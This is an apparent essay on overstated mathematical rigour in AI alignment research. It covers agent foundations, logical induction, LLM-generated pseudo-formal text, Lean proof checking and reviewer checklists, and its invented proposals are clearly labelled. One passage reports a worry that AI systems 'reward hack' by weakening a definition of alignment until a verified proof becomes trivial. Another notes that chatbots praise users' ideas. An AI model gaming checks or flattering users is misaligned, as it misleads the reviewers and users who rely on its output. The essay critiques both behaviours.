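A definition that fails can also lead to a better one. In a forum exchange about theories of intelligence, one commenter recalled the astronomers who wrongly assumed that planets move in circles. Their successors, rather than the sceptics who thought planets too messy for any simple rule, eventually found the right curve. Richard Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to formalise, and that sociologists studying happiness could spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. He has since reported a dramatic change of mind and would now treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

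Much of the argument over mathematical alignment research is about which of these fields it resembles. The argument mostly concerns *agent foundations*, the search for mathematical theories of idealised agents.

### Why expect mathematics to help?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, argued to Rohin Shah that nobody can extrapolate safely from experiments without theory. Kosoy also mentioned making a sandwich that morning without any theory. Shah pointed out that the ingredients had presumably been in a slightly new arrangement, and asked why reasoning about AI risk should be different.

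Kosoy's answer names three differences between understanding AI risk and making a sandwich. Understanding AI risk takes knowledge built up over generations, and human intuition did not evolve for it. The quality of a sandwich depends on human taste, but which kinds of agents can exist does not. And a cook can easily try again, while a mistake with powerful AI may do too much harm. In such cases mathematics makes reasoning easier to inspect and favours simple explanations, so researchers can reach sound conclusions from fewer observations. Kosoy expected less benefit from exact numbers, since most alignment models would contain only rough estimates. The success of deep learning is consistent with this argument, because engineers achieved it with modest theory and a great deal of low-stakes trial and error.

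A mathematician replied that research in pure mathematics is itself fuzzy and intuitive, and that mathematicians do misunderstand one another's definitions. Kosoy answered that people still agree about a proof far more easily than about an informal argument, and that software can check proofs. Kosoy is right about proofs. When Harwood and Gillen found the invalid step in the work on natural latents, nobody could argue that it was a matter of interpretation. But mathiness arises in the prose that accompanies a proof, which doesn't have this advantage.

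Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* sets out a plan for testing theory against reality. Researchers would first develop the theory of agents until they could propose safety methods with high confidence. They would then run tests designed to do little harm if the theory turned out to be wrong. If the tests revealed problems, they would return to the theory, and otherwise they would move on to more ambitious tests. Kosoy concedes that the first stage is far from complete, and explains when to revise a theory but not when to stop looking for one. To people who doubt that such a theory is possible, Kosoy replies that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt. One reader saw no basis for assuming that mathematics is the safer route, and doubted that anyone could use it to get from atoms to human values.

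David Manheim defended mathematical safety work in 2023 on more practical grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once its leading advocate, had said that too little time remained for it to have much effect. Manheim thought this premature:

- Machine-learning researchers were already studying problems that theorists had identified years earlier.
- Nobody could be sure that time was short.
- Methods that control AI of roughly human ability might fail on much stronger systems.
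- Work on language models was not badly short of money, and not every mathematician would be equally suited to it.

Manheim also considered the work unlikely to speed up dangerous AI, though one reader reported holding back several ideas for more than a year for fear that they would. These are reasons to fund a kind of research, but a funder could accept all of them and still not know whether a particular definition is any good.

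### The comparison with Lacan

The opposing view, raised earlier in a forum thread about proofs, is that a mathematical gloss on ideas from psychology or machine learning confuses people more than it helps them. In 2026 IanWS, who had recently begun research in the area, made a version of this argument by comparing agent foundations with continental philosophy, mainly the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who wrote graphs and equations about the self, language and desire. Readers can enjoy puzzling these out, but they learn little that would help them predict how anyone behaves. IanWS warned that alignment researchers were similarly building theories on top of theories.

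Its example was a series by Andrew Critch on "boundaries". The series starts with everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life, and later defines a boundary using an approximate *Markov blanket*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system from another, so that someone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. IanWS liked the series but worried that the definition gave an inherently approximate idea unjustified precision.

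That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't amount to a charge of mathiness, which would require a sentence that claims more than the definition supports. Approximate definitions can also specify their errors exactly, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, whose mediation condition resembles a Markov blanket.

Some readers thought the post accused the field of both too little rigour and too much formality. Another reader listed theorists whose posts were clear and careful. IanWS had considered analytic philosophers more explicit about their assumptions, but this reader pointed out that they also often begin with thought experiments. IanWS replied that the post was not an attack on agent foundations as such, and that authors should state their assumptions, ideally as axioms, so that others can judge whether a theory is defensible.

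A defender argued that theory is unavoidable because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. In the defender's metaphor, it is better to spend decades inventing a flashlight that shines through walls than to map the pavement under the street lamps. Another commenter agreed that such experiments are impossible but thought current systems still provide evidence about the kind of superintelligence people are likely to build. The reply was that an AI might invent an entirely new kind of AI.

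### Why not try the theories on language models?

A commenter who had given a talk on agent foundations asked why nobody had checked whether ChatGPT's internal calculations resemble logical induction, or whether Claude finds natural abstractions. These theories are supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 researchers have had machines that can at least simulate one. The papers the commenter knew of mostly put questions to a chatbot and recorded the answers, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. The commenter would also have welcomed a negative result if it explained why the mathematics didn't carry over.

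We can't experiment on superintelligence, but that only excuses a lack of experiments for claims about superintelligence alone. A claim about all agents can already be shown false by experiments on the agents we have.

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives a different defence. Altair spends the working day reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and can't think how an experiment would help at this stage. Altair's model is computability theory, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, apparently without experiments. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing wanted to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted to not being very confident about the history.

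A bigger difficulty is that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. One sympathetic reader suggested that agents might turn out to be more like the complex systems that scientists have to observe and simulate. An anonymous critic, who complained of an "unjustified appearance of rigor", pointed out that humans and language models can both be tested. Altair responded that "no experiments" didn't mean no contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions are realistic and intends to look for applications once a theory makes strong claims, though after more than three years there was no such theory yet. Altair's answer is fair, provided that nobody cites the unfinished theory to support a claim about AI.

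Some theorists have made predictions about existing models. In a comment on Altair's post, Cole Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at a task based on the *universal distribution*, and they did. The universal distribution is an idealised predictor that favours sequences short programs can produce. Wyeth described the wider idea, that language models approximate this predictor when they learn from a prompt, as very loose.

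### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) probably contains the field's best example of a definition that constrains. The paper aims to give a theory of uncertainty about facts that follow from logic alone. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit isn't that sure, and ordinary probability theory can't describe their uncertainty.

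They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Prices change from day to day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into trades. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings has no upper limit over time but does have a lower one. The criterion is:

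*A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.*

Without the limit on traders, the definition would exclude every real reasoner. In the classical version of this idea, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a sure profit, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), states the main theorem, which is that for any process that proves theorems in this way, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. The definition can therefore be met, though not by every sequence of prices.

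In a logical inductor, the price of every claim eventually settles. Suppose the price of some claim swung between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its profit would have no limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor. Any price that fails to settle must cross some pair of levels infinitely often, so some trader can profit in the same way. The full proof has to handle details, such as the requirement that trades vary continuously with prices.

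| Prices | What a trader can gain | Logical inductor? |
|---|---|---|
| One claim swings between 40% and 60% forever | 20 cents a round, without limit | No |
| "The nth digit of π is a 7" costs 30 cents for every n | About 20 cents a share by selling one, waiting for the answer and repeating, if a tenth of the digits are 7s | No |
| Nonsense for the first million days, then the prices of a logical inductor | A limited sum | Yes |

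The convergence argument depends little on logic, since it would work for shares in anything whose price stays between fixed bounds. But the criterion implies much more than convergence. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner about logic, several of them decades old. They designed the criterion for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow.

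The last row of the table shows the drawback of this generality. A trader can win only a finite amount in a million days, so the criterion allows any prices during that time. It guarantees nothing about any particular day, and Nate Soares made the same objection to Wentworth's theorems about infinite systems. The algorithm is also impractically slow, since each day it has to find prices that a growing collection of traders can't exploit.

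Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations in their introduction. The properties hold only in the long run, "with poor convergence bounds", and the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Even so, their abstract says that a logical inductor learns some facts "in a timely manner", which sounds like a claim about speed. In the theorems, the phrase means that the nth claim in a sequence has a good price by about day n, once n is large enough, and nobody knows in advance how large n must be.

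### Exploratory or inflated?

The paper differs from inflated formalism more in its candour about its status and limits than in its difficulty. Forum writers often try to be similarly candid by putting an "epistemic status" label at the top of a post, but IanWS argued that in practice the label works as permission to say anything. A label on a whole post also can't stop a single sentence from misleading a reader. Wentworth's sentence about what his theorems showed mixed a belief with the results, and a general warning elsewhere would not have separated them.

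Authors who record what would make them drop a definition are harder to find. Wentworth, whose natural abstractions programme is still tentative, once wrote that if theory ran ahead of expectations while practice fell behind, the theory might be losing touch with reality. He wasn't worried at the time. After Wentworth's attempt at a practical product failed, Altair's anonymous critic quoted the remark against him and complained that he still didn't seem worried. Wentworth and the critic may disagree about whether the warning applies, but they have a specific claim to argue about because he wrote it down.

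Many agent foundations researchers justify early mathematics by saying that people are confused about agency. *We are confused about agency*, a speculative post by someone deeply engaged with this research culture, describes the phrase as a common membership signal, usually offered as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematical work is done. Confusion is a good reason to explore, but a programme justified by it needs some way to tell when the confusion has been resolved. Otherwise, no result could count for or against the programme.

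An author can say what would make them drop a definition in a couple of sentences. Suppose someone writes: "This definition of an agent is a first attempt. It should include a chess program and exclude a thermostat, and I will drop it if it can't." Any reader can then try the definition on a thermostat. If the definition counts the thermostat as an agent and the author drops it, other researchers have learned that it left out something that matters about agents. If the author decides instead that thermostats are agents, readers should ask what the definition still excludes.

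## What changes when AI systems write the mathematics?

Anyone can now ask a language model for a definition, a theorem and a proof. Text that looks formal therefore takes almost no effort to produce, whether or not it means anything. But it has also become much easier to write real proofs and check them with software.

### Equations on request

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, September 2025) warns people who have come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made a discovery. Typically the person has never published in the field, and the chatbot has told them the idea is important and often helped put it into mathematical terms. The ideas often mix several fields, and newly coined terms are common, as are words such as "recursive", "quantum", "emergent" and "coherence".

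An invented passage shows what the mathematics in such a text can look like:

> Let Ψ be the coherence field of an agent. Alignment emerges when the recursive operator R satisfies
>
> lim(n→∞) Rⁿ(Ψ ⊗ H) = 1
>
> where H is the Hamiltonian of human values.

An operator turns one thing into another, but the passage doesn't define R's inputs or outputs. In physics, a Hamiltonian represents the energy of a system, and nobody has proposed a way to measure the energy of human values. The sign ⊗ combines vectors or similar objects, but the passage gives no reason to think Ψ and H are vectors. In writing of this kind, the next paragraph usually returns to prose about trust or harmony without using the equation, so deleting the equation wouldn't affect the rest of the text.

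The symbols in Eriksson's meaningless equation were unrelated to the text around it. A language model can write a meaningless equation whose symbols are all named after terms in the text, so a reader who checks them against it will find that they match.

eggsyntax suggests describing the idea to a different model, with its memory off and without revealing whose idea it is, because models tend to praise work that users present as their own. The next step is to state a testable hypothesis and run an experiment. A commenter objected that scientists often work without either. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the advice, because the failed ideas are often sets of "fuzzy descriptive claims" whose terms are too imprecise to predict anything.

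In a footnote, eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from the demand for an experiment. A theorem about an idealised agent may qualify, but only until its author draws a conclusion about real AI systems. eggsyntax also warns against dismissing an idea just because an AI system helped with it.

### Limits on submissions

LessWrong receives many of these texts. Raemon, who helps run the site, estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day submitted a post about discovering "an emergent, recursive process" while talking with a language model, and suspected that the models were recommending the site.

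In 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users had to add significant value to what the AI produced, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. LessWrong has since replaced most of these rules. In a discussion of AI writing on the site, a participant who appeared to be a moderator mentioned about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and 5 to 15 minutes a day spent skimming. That leaves roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post, which is enough time to recognise a style but not to check a lemma.

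arXiv, the largest public server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), has tightened its rules four times in a year:

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | In computer science, review articles and position papers must already have passed peer review |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
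| May 2026 | Authors who submit careless AI-generated work face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each author may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first rule, and Gault (2026) describes the other three. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, went further, and its director, Cohen (2026), reports that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away most papers about AI, including "theories about the future of AI".

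According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault quotes arXiv's complaint about a marked increase in "dense, AI-written papers".

The author cap took effect on 1 October, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that month. One month's total doesn't show that the cap failed, since there might have been more submissions without it.

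arXiv's rules mainly limit who may submit and how often. They can slow the supply of what Romer called lemons, but a loose theorem from an author who submits one paper a month will pass. The first rule may even encourage formalism. A conceptual argument about alignment, written in prose, could count as a position paper and need peer review first, while the same argument with a theorem attached could look like new research. Whether authors have responded in this way is an open question.

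### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

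OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements or clarified assumptions. A group of mathematicians who campaign against AI's effects on their subject called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. OpenAI replied that it welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors when it finds them, and withdraws papers it can't repair. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise the company and who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

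Under Romer's distinction, the wrong sign was an ordinary error, and OpenAI explained the gap in each withdrawn paper. The corrected statements and assumptions are more relevant to mathiness because they change what a paper claims.

None of the three withdrawn papers came with a computer-checked proof. About 45% of the 722 came with code in Lean, a *proof assistant* (software that checks every step of a formal proof). Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs that nobody needs to trust in advance. The check is therefore the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

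Checking a proof in Lean used to take experts a long time. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician, now uses AI to check his own research this way, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model. Alignment theorists could benefit too. Harwood and Gillen needed several days to confirm that one step in the proof about natural latents was invalid, and Lean would not have accepted the proof with that step in it.

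### What does a check in Lean establish?

Suppose a writer wants to prove that an AI system is aligned, and uses Lean to do it:

1. The writer starts with an idea in ordinary words, "this system is aligned".
2. The writer turns the idea into a formal definition. Lean checks that the definition is well formed, but cannot compare it with the idea.
3. The writer uses the definition to state a theorem.
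4. The writer, or a language model, supplies a proof, and the kernel checks that every step follows.
5. The writer describes the theorem in prose, where readers give "aligned" its everyday meaning again.

Lean guarantees that the proof is valid. The argument can still go wrong if the definition misses the idea or the prose claims more than the theorem establishes.

Pure mathematics has similar problems, though they are usually easier to spot. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

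A check may also cover less than the paper. Among 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" may wrongly assume that Lean has checked the main result.

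OpenAI's December 2026 papers on four-dimensional spheres need the same care. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also the standard sphere as far as calculus is concerned. One exception, called an exotic sphere, is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The six manuscripts go further and claim that there are infinitely many.

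Reading a formal statement can be a large job. Xena describes a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the hardest ones. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

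The kernel can also have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a prediction that people will find more such bugs, and a judgement that Lean has a good record but is now in "uncharted territory". Developers can fix a kernel, and other programs can check the same proof independently. Neither step would catch a poor definition, because the proof itself is valid.

### A verified theorem about nothing

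Here is an invented definition of alignment, with a theorem and its complete proof, in Lean:

```
def Aligned {History Action : Type} (act : History → Action) : Prop :=
  ∃ value : History → Action → Nat, ∀ h a, value h a ≤ value h (act h)

theorem every_system_is_aligned {History Action : Type}
    (act : History → Action) : Aligned act :=
  ⟨fun _ _ => 0, fun _ _ => Nat.le_refl 0⟩
```

The first two lines define a system as a rule that picks an action after each history. The system is aligned if actions can be scored so that no action ever scores higher than the one it picks. In prose, this could become "an aligned system always does what is best by some standard of value", which sounds reasonable. But the proof in the last line gives every action a score of 0, so no action scores higher than any other, and every possible system counts as aligned, including one that poisons its users.

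The definition is vacuous in the same way as the utility functions that Shah criticised. A correct proof doesn't fix this, and checking the proof in Lean could make the problem worse, because an author could then truthfully write that a computer has verified the theorem.

A definition can also be useless because nothing satisfies it. With two possible histories and three actions, there are 3² = 9 possible systems, some of which disobey their operators. The table compares three definitions.

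| A system is aligned if | Aligned systems | "Every system is aligned" | "Every aligned system obeys its operator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under some scoring, no action scores higher than its own | 9 of 9 | Provable | False |
| Under some scoring, its own action scores higher than *every* action, including itself | 0 of 9 | False | Provable |
| Under one fixed scoring, with a single best action after each history, it always picks that action | 1 of 9 | False | Provable only if the best actions are obedient ones |

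The second definition differs from the first only in using < instead of ≤. No action can score higher than itself, so no system counts as aligned, and any claim about all aligned systems is automatically true. Lean would accept a proof that they all obey their operators or a proof that they all disobey. Only the third definition makes the theorem depend on how the system behaves.

This limits an argument that works well in mathematics. For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. That is reasonable if a slip in the definitions would probably make the statement false, as happens when Fermat's Last Theorem is stated without excluding zero. In the table, the slips make one of the theorems easier to prove, so a successful proof is poor evidence that a definition of "aligned" is a good one.

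Some sceptics quoted by Xena worry that AI systems will "reward hack", meaning that they will satisfy the check without doing what people wanted. A model asked for any verified theorem about alignment could weaken the definition until the proof became easy. Lean would show the user the same message whether or not the model had done this.

Lean does make this kind of emptiness easier to find once someone looks for it. The definition above takes two lines, and a reader can see the "some" in it (the symbol ∃), whereas a prose paper might spread the same idea over several pages. A reader who trusts the kernel can also skip the proof and spend the time on the definitions.

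In a forum discussion about formal methods in alignment, one participant suggested listing the assumptions behind each safety proposal and ranking the proposals by how well grounded those assumptions are. Another replied that formalisation begins only after someone has accepted the assumptions, and that formal methods don't test them. Both are right, since Lean can show which assumptions a proof uses, but people still have to judge whether they are true.

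### Claims that match the check

Software engineers have an advantage here because some properties of programs have exact definitions that everyone accepts. For a compression library, one natural test is whether decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Lean's creator, de Moura, describes in *Lean* (2026) a general-purpose AI that translated such a library into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input.

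A careful description of such a result has to name both the program and the property. The proof is about the Lean translation, not the original C library. If the property is the one above, the proof doesn't show that the program is fast, or even that it makes files smaller, since a program that returned every file unchanged would also have that property.

A writer who stays within these limits can say that "for every input, the Lean version recovers the original file." The more striking claim that "AI has proved that compression software is safe" would be mathiness.

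Alignment writers can copy the wording more easily than the result, because programmers agree that decompression should return the original file, while alignment researchers have not agreed on a comparable definition of "aligned". An equally careful statement of the invented theorem would be "for every system, there is a scoring under which no action beats the one it picks", which readers would not mistake for evidence of safety.

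Even correct proofs of well-posed problems may not give researchers everything they want. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that mathematics has several related goals, including proving theorems, solving problems, understanding the world and building a community of mathematicians. These goals normally go together, but AI can pursue one without the others. Tao connects this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. For example, producing many proofs that nobody reads or understands would solve many problems without benefiting mathematicians.

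The October manuscripts give this worry some support. theHigherGeometer quotes a complaint that most of them, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read. The same post describes someone asking Claude for a clearer account of one of the proofs and getting one, so AI may also help people understand the mathematics if they ask.

The number of proofs is an even worse measure of progress in alignment. Mathematicians have stated a famous conjecture exactly and tried to settle it, often for decades, so a proof gives them an answer they wanted. A model can produce a new definition of alignment and a theorem about it in the same minute, and the theorem answers a question nobody had asked.

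## How can a reviewer detect it?

Referees in pure mathematics mainly judge whether a proof is correct and interesting, but reviewers of alignment work also have to compare the proof with the author's claims about it. Much of that comparison needs only school mathematics. The checks below take roughly an hour for a short proposal or for the main theorem of a longer paper.

| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
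| Restate the theorem literally in words and compare it with the abstract | 10 |
| Put a trivial object into the definitions | 5 |
| Name a case that the definition excludes | 5 |
| Find where the proof uses each assumption | 10 |
| Unfold the proof | 10 |
| Build the smallest concrete example | 10 |
| Search for the idea under older names | 7 |
| Delete the symbols and see what disappears | 3 |

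### An invented proposal

Nobody submitted the following proposal. It is an invention, and its faults are deliberate.

> **Geometric Guarantees for Value Alignment**
>
> *Abstract.* We give the first mathematical guarantee that an aligned AI system stays aligned during further training.
>
> *Setting.* A policy is a rule that determines what an AI system does. Let d(π, π′) be the distance between policies π and π′. The value map φ sends each policy π to a point φ(π) in value space that represents the policy's values. Let v* be the point that represents true human values.
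>
> *Definition.* A policy π is ε-aligned if the distance from φ(π) to v* is at most ε.
>
> *Theorem.* Suppose φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance from φ(π) to φ(π′) is at most L × d(π, π′). If π is ε-aligned and d(π, π′) ≤ δ, then π′ is (ε + Lδ)-aligned.
>
> *Discussion.* Alignment is therefore robust. Once developers have an aligned system, they can safely keep training it in small steps.

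Restated literally with ε = 0.1, L = 2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem is that if one rule's point is within 0.1 of v*, a second rule is within 0.05 of the first, and the map at most doubles distances, then the second rule's point is within 0.2 of v*. The abstract and discussion make broader claims about training, which doesn't appear in the theorem, and about multiple small steps, when the theorem covers only one. Each step of 0.05 can add 0.1 to the bound, so the theorem allows a distance of 1.1 after ten steps and 100.1 after a thousand. It also assumes that the starting system is already aligned.

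The trivial object to try is a map that sends every policy to v*. It never stretches a distance, so it meets the Lipschitz condition for any L. Every policy then counts as perfectly aligned, including one that poisons its users, and the theorem is still true. A tolerance of 0.1 is also meaningless until the author gives value space a unit. If we shrink every distance from v* by a factor of 1,000, a policy that was 50 units away is now 0.05 away and counts as 0.1-aligned.

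A reviewer should ask for one system, real or imaginary, that counts as misaligned under the definition, with the calculation that shows it. The author can't yet supply one, because the proposal never specifies φ. Conant and Ashby could not have named a rule that failed their definition of a model, since all 256 rules in the earlier example satisfied it.

Next, the reviewer looks for the place where the proof uses each assumption. The proof uses the distances and the Lipschitz condition, but never uses the assumption that π is a policy or that v* represents human values. The reviewer can therefore replace policies with towns, φ with average temperature and v* with 20 degrees. The result is then that if temperature changes slowly with distance, a town close to a pleasantly warm town is also fairly warm.

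The argument depends entirely on the Lipschitz condition, so the reviewer should ask whether it is plausible. Suppose d is the share of situations in which two policies act differently. A policy that matches a perfectly aligned one except in one situation in a million, where it sabotages a power grid, is at distance 0.000001 from it. If the second policy's point is 5 units from v*, L must be at least 5 million, and the condition then only guarantees that a policy within 0.05 of the aligned one is within 250,000 units of v*. Another choice of d might put the two policies further apart, but developers would then need a way to tell whether a training step was small under that d.

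The proof unfolds to one line, the triangle inequality, which is the fact that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

distance from φ(π′) to v* ≤ distance from φ(π′) to φ(π) + distance from φ(π) to v* ≤ Lδ + ε = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

In the simplest example, a system only answers yes-or-no questions, and truthfulness is the only human value. Let φ be the share of questions it answers truthfully, so v* is 1, and let d be the share of questions on which two systems differ. L is then 1. If a system is truthful 90% of the time and developers change 5% of its answers, it remains truthful at least 85% of the time. This is correct but obvious without a theorem. The definition also ignores which answers change, and the 5% could include every question about drug doses.

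A reviewer looking for older names for the idea could start with "Lipschitz" and "robustness". Machine-learning researchers already use Lipschitz bounds to prove that a small change to an image can't change a classifier's answer. Under the translation test described earlier, the proposal adds only the word "values" to this work.

Without symbols, the argument is that if a system's values are close to ours, and small changes to a system make only small changes to its values, then a slightly changed system's values will still be fairly close to ours. This version omits only the rule for adding up the errors, and it makes the doubtful second premise easier to see.

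### Alice and Bob

Building a small example can take much longer than ten minutes when the claim is more abstract, but it can also settle a dispute that general argument has not. Before his review of natural abstractions, Nate Soares had disputed John Wentworth's claim that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent. Wentworth's reason was that a group of traders has no circular preferences but will still pass up a certain gain. Soares worked on the claim until he had two people and two offers from an alien:

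| Offer | Alice | Bob | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$1 | +$3 | Alice |
| Second | +$3 | −$1 | Bob |
| Both together | +$2 | +$2 | Nobody |

A market that needs everyone's consent refuses each offer, so Alice and Bob each miss out on $2. The error is easy to find in this form. They could accept the first offer and Bob could pay Alice $2 from his gain, leaving each of them $1 better off. If they can't pay each other, they could agree to accept all such offers before they know which of them each offer will favour. If each offer is equally likely to favour either of them, both expect to gain $1 per offer. The claim therefore holds only for traders who can neither pay each other nor make contracts.

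Soares had made the objection in general terms several times without getting it across. Once Wentworth saw the example, he appeared to change his mind immediately, and he later said that Soares's write-up had not misrepresented his views in any important way. Soares thinks that finding an example like this is much of the hard work in judging a technical claim, and that too few people in the field do it.

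### Questions for authors and reviewers

Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* suggests that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. The author in the invented example could not use the theorem to decide whether to continue a training run, because nobody can calculate φ or L.

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" In their example, a paper that improves performance with one simple idea and also reports two negative results deserves more credit than a paper that gets the same improvement from three ideas without testing which of them mattered, though the first may look less impressive. A reviewer of theory can similarly ask whether they would have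 liked the invented proposal more if its one-line proof had filled ten pages.

Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, without approving of it.

### The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose agent foundations research it found hard to judge. MIRI nominated five recent results. Open Philanthropy recruited four technical advisers, including Steinhardt, and eight outside reviewers. One of its staff members also spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Open Philanthropy then published nine reviews of the three finished papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

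The first paper implements reflection, which lets a logic used in proof assistants reason about its own proofs. "Inductive Coherence" gives a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. The third paper, on unbounded delays, concerns a forecaster who predicts the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish.

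*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), MIRI's reply, includes a table that compares forecasts Soares made before the reviews with what the reviewers wrote. For each paper, he estimated the probability that an outside reviewer would rate it "good".

| Paper | Forecast of "good" | Outside reviewers | Advisers, on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
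| Reflection | 10% | Exceptionally well written, and about 20 people in the world could start such a project at once | One "fairly typical", one less promising than usual |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | One not particularly interested, one not extremely impressed | Between no special relevance and less promising than usual |
| Unbounded delays | 8% | One found gaps in the main proof, and one thought it added very little | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |

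Soares was most wrong about the paper that did best, but that paper had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding qualified people.

The reviewers of the delays paper disagreed about basic facts. The first thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The second thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. The second also believed no earlier work had considered unbounded delays, but the first cited a 2013 theorem that covers them. Only the first identified specific faulty steps. The adviser called the technical quality reasonable.

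One of those steps fails when we substitute an extreme case. The proof takes a bound on the probability that a random quantity reaches a fixed level and applies it to a level that is itself random. If that level is the random quantity itself, the quantity always reaches it, so the probability is 1, but the bound is less than 1. The reviewer suspected that someone could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After the review, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper.

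The same reviewer compared MIRI's announcement with the theorem. MIRI wrote that, in a certain technical sense, its algorithm ends up with the correct probabilities for any predictable subsequence of the observations. The reviewer doubted that the theorem meant this. Delays hardly matter in the long run if all the computations are of one type, but if there are several types, the forecaster needs some information to tell them apart. Soares answered that the forecaster sees each program's number and finishing time, and that MIRI wanted it to face all computations at once and learn the predictable ones. He agreed that this was very difficult, and said that was why the theorem makes such strong assumptions. His answer defends the theorem better than it defends the announcement, which doesn't mention that the algorithm must already have access to an optimal forecaster for the subsequence.

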